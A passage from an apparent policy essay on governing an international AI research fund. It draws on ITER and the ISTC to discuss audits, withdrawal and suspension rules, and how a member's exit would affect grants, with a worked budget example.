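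Even these audits did not address the main criticism. American congressional investigators concluded that the grants had helped weapons institutes recruit younger scientists and keep important staff, The Moscow Times reported. In 2008 Congress objected that some of the institutes were also working on Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant. An auditor could have found every dollar properly spent on civilian research and still missed both problems, because a grant for one project frees an institute's other money and staff for other work.

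An AI fund would face the same difficulty with a laboratory that does both safety and military work. It can reduce the problem by choosing the institution carefully before making a grant, and by paying for specific people and experiments, with little for overheads. The ISTC limited overheads to 10% of direct costs. Auditors could check computing time by comparing the hours in the machine's log with the experiments in the final report. If a laboratory keeps postponing access to the log, the fund should stop payment, even if the accounts are tidy.

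### Suspension and exit

ITER is hard to leave. No member could give notice until the agreement had been in force for ten years, and Europe, as host, may not withdraw at all. A member that gives notice remains in ITER until the end of the following financial year, and it still owes its share of the construction cost after it leaves.

ITER members are also hard to expel, since the agreement has no article on suspension or expulsion. Russia has kept its place despite European sanctions over Ukraine, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported, whereas CERN ended most of its cooperation with the country. Russia's payment in equipment probably helped it stay. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said in December 2026 that the project could not go on without Russia, which supplies parts that no other country makes, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает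 более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). He had reason to be polite, since he was speaking at a congress in St Petersburg and the Russian state agency TASS reported his words. Still, replacing one of seven suppliers in a half-built reactor would be slow and expensive.

A rule that makes it hard to remove a rival is useful if the founders want to keep specialists in contact through a crisis. But it could destroy the fund if Western parliaments refused to pay for one that included a country at war with their friends.

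The ISTC was much easier to leave. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* reports that its agreement applied only provisionally from March 1994, pending ratification by the Russian parliament. Under the protocol reproduced by the National Academies, a member could withdraw on six months' notice. President Dmitry Medvedev announced in August 2010 that Russia would withdraw. Russian officials considered the centre's work finished, disliked its tax-free status and feared spying. By then Russia's economy had recovered, and foreign aid had become an embarrassment.

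About 340 projects then had an uncertain future for nine months. In June 2011, Russia agreed to let every approved project finish before it gave formal notice. The Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan, as ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement* records. The departure was orderly because Russia chose to negotiate; the short notice period would have allowed a much more disruptive exit. Members had to pay any contribution they had already committed to the centre's running costs, but this did not protect the projects.

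An AI fund could require a year's notice of withdrawal and let approved projects finish. The founders should list beforehand the grounds for suspension, such as unpaid dues, refusal of an audit or misuse of confidential results. A member could lose its vote first, then its right to new grants, and its current grants only in the worst cases.

War is the hardest case to write rules for. If China attacked Taiwan, sanctions might forbid Western members from paying Chinese teams, even if the fund's rules allowed it. The founders could write a clause that automatically freezes payments in that case but keeps membership and the incident contacts in place. The clause is failing if members use it over disputes unrelated to the fund, or if a government stops paying and attending without formally leaving.

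### If China left after one year

For example, a fund might plan to spend $100 million a year for three years, with 20% coming from China. If China paid its $20 million in the first year and then withdrew, the fund would have $160 million for the remaining two years instead of the planned $200 million.

Suppose every grant is worth $1 million, and 30 of the best 100 proposals each year come from Chinese teams. Suppose also that each of those 100 has a research value of one unit, that a proposal just below them has a value of 0.7, and that value falls in proportion when the fund cuts a grant.

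| Arrangement | Grants in years 1, 2 and 3, in $ million | Who loses money | Research value over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 100, 80, 80 | Every team, by a fifth in years 2 and 3 | 260 |
| National pots with joint calls | 100, 80, 80 | Chinese teams only | 251 |
| Common pot with a $40 million reserve | 60, 100, 100 | Applicants in year 1 | 260 |

In the common pot, experts rank all the proposals together and the fund pays for the best, wherever they come from. If China leaves, the ranking stays the same, but every team loses money. An equal cut may also do more damage than the table shows. If half of a $1 million grant goes on equipment, losing $200,000 takes away 40% of the money for the work itself. The fund would often do better to pay existing grants in full and make fewer new ones.

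The common pot also has a political weakness. If China left, it would contribute nothing while its teams continued to win grants. If the remaining governments then barred those teams, the fund would have to replace 10 of its 80 best-value grants with weaker ones, and the total would fall to 254. The rules should therefore state from the start whether a team can apply when its government does not contribute.

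With national pots, the other countries' teams lose nothing if China leaves, which is a strong attraction for their parliaments. But the fund gets 97 units of value a year instead of 100, even if nobody ever leaves. China's $20 million pays for only 20 of the 30 good Chinese proposals, and the other members' $80 million goes partly to 10 weaker ones from elsewhere. This loss shrinks as each country's share of the money gets closer to its share of good proposals, and it would disappear if Chinese teams had exactly 20 of the best 100.

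A reserve adds no money to the fund. To cover the whole gap, the fund must hold back $40 million in the first year, so 40 good proposals have to wait or go elsewhere. AI changes so quickly that a year's wait can make a project pointless. A smaller reserve of $13.3 million would spread the loss evenly, leaving $86.7 million for grants each year. If China stayed, the fund could spend the reserve later.

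Payment a year in advance would halve the shortfall. Each member would deposit its second-year contribution before the first grants went out and forfeit it if it left without notice. If China left, its deposit would cover its share of the second year, leaving $20 million missing in the third. The same clause would apply if the United States left, and it suits American budget law fairly well, because Congress can more easily approve one larger payment now than promise money for later years.

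A common pot with advance payment and a small reserve would best protect the quality of the research. National pots make more sense if the members' laws forbid them from funding one another's teams, or if their parliaments would never accept a grant to a country that had left.
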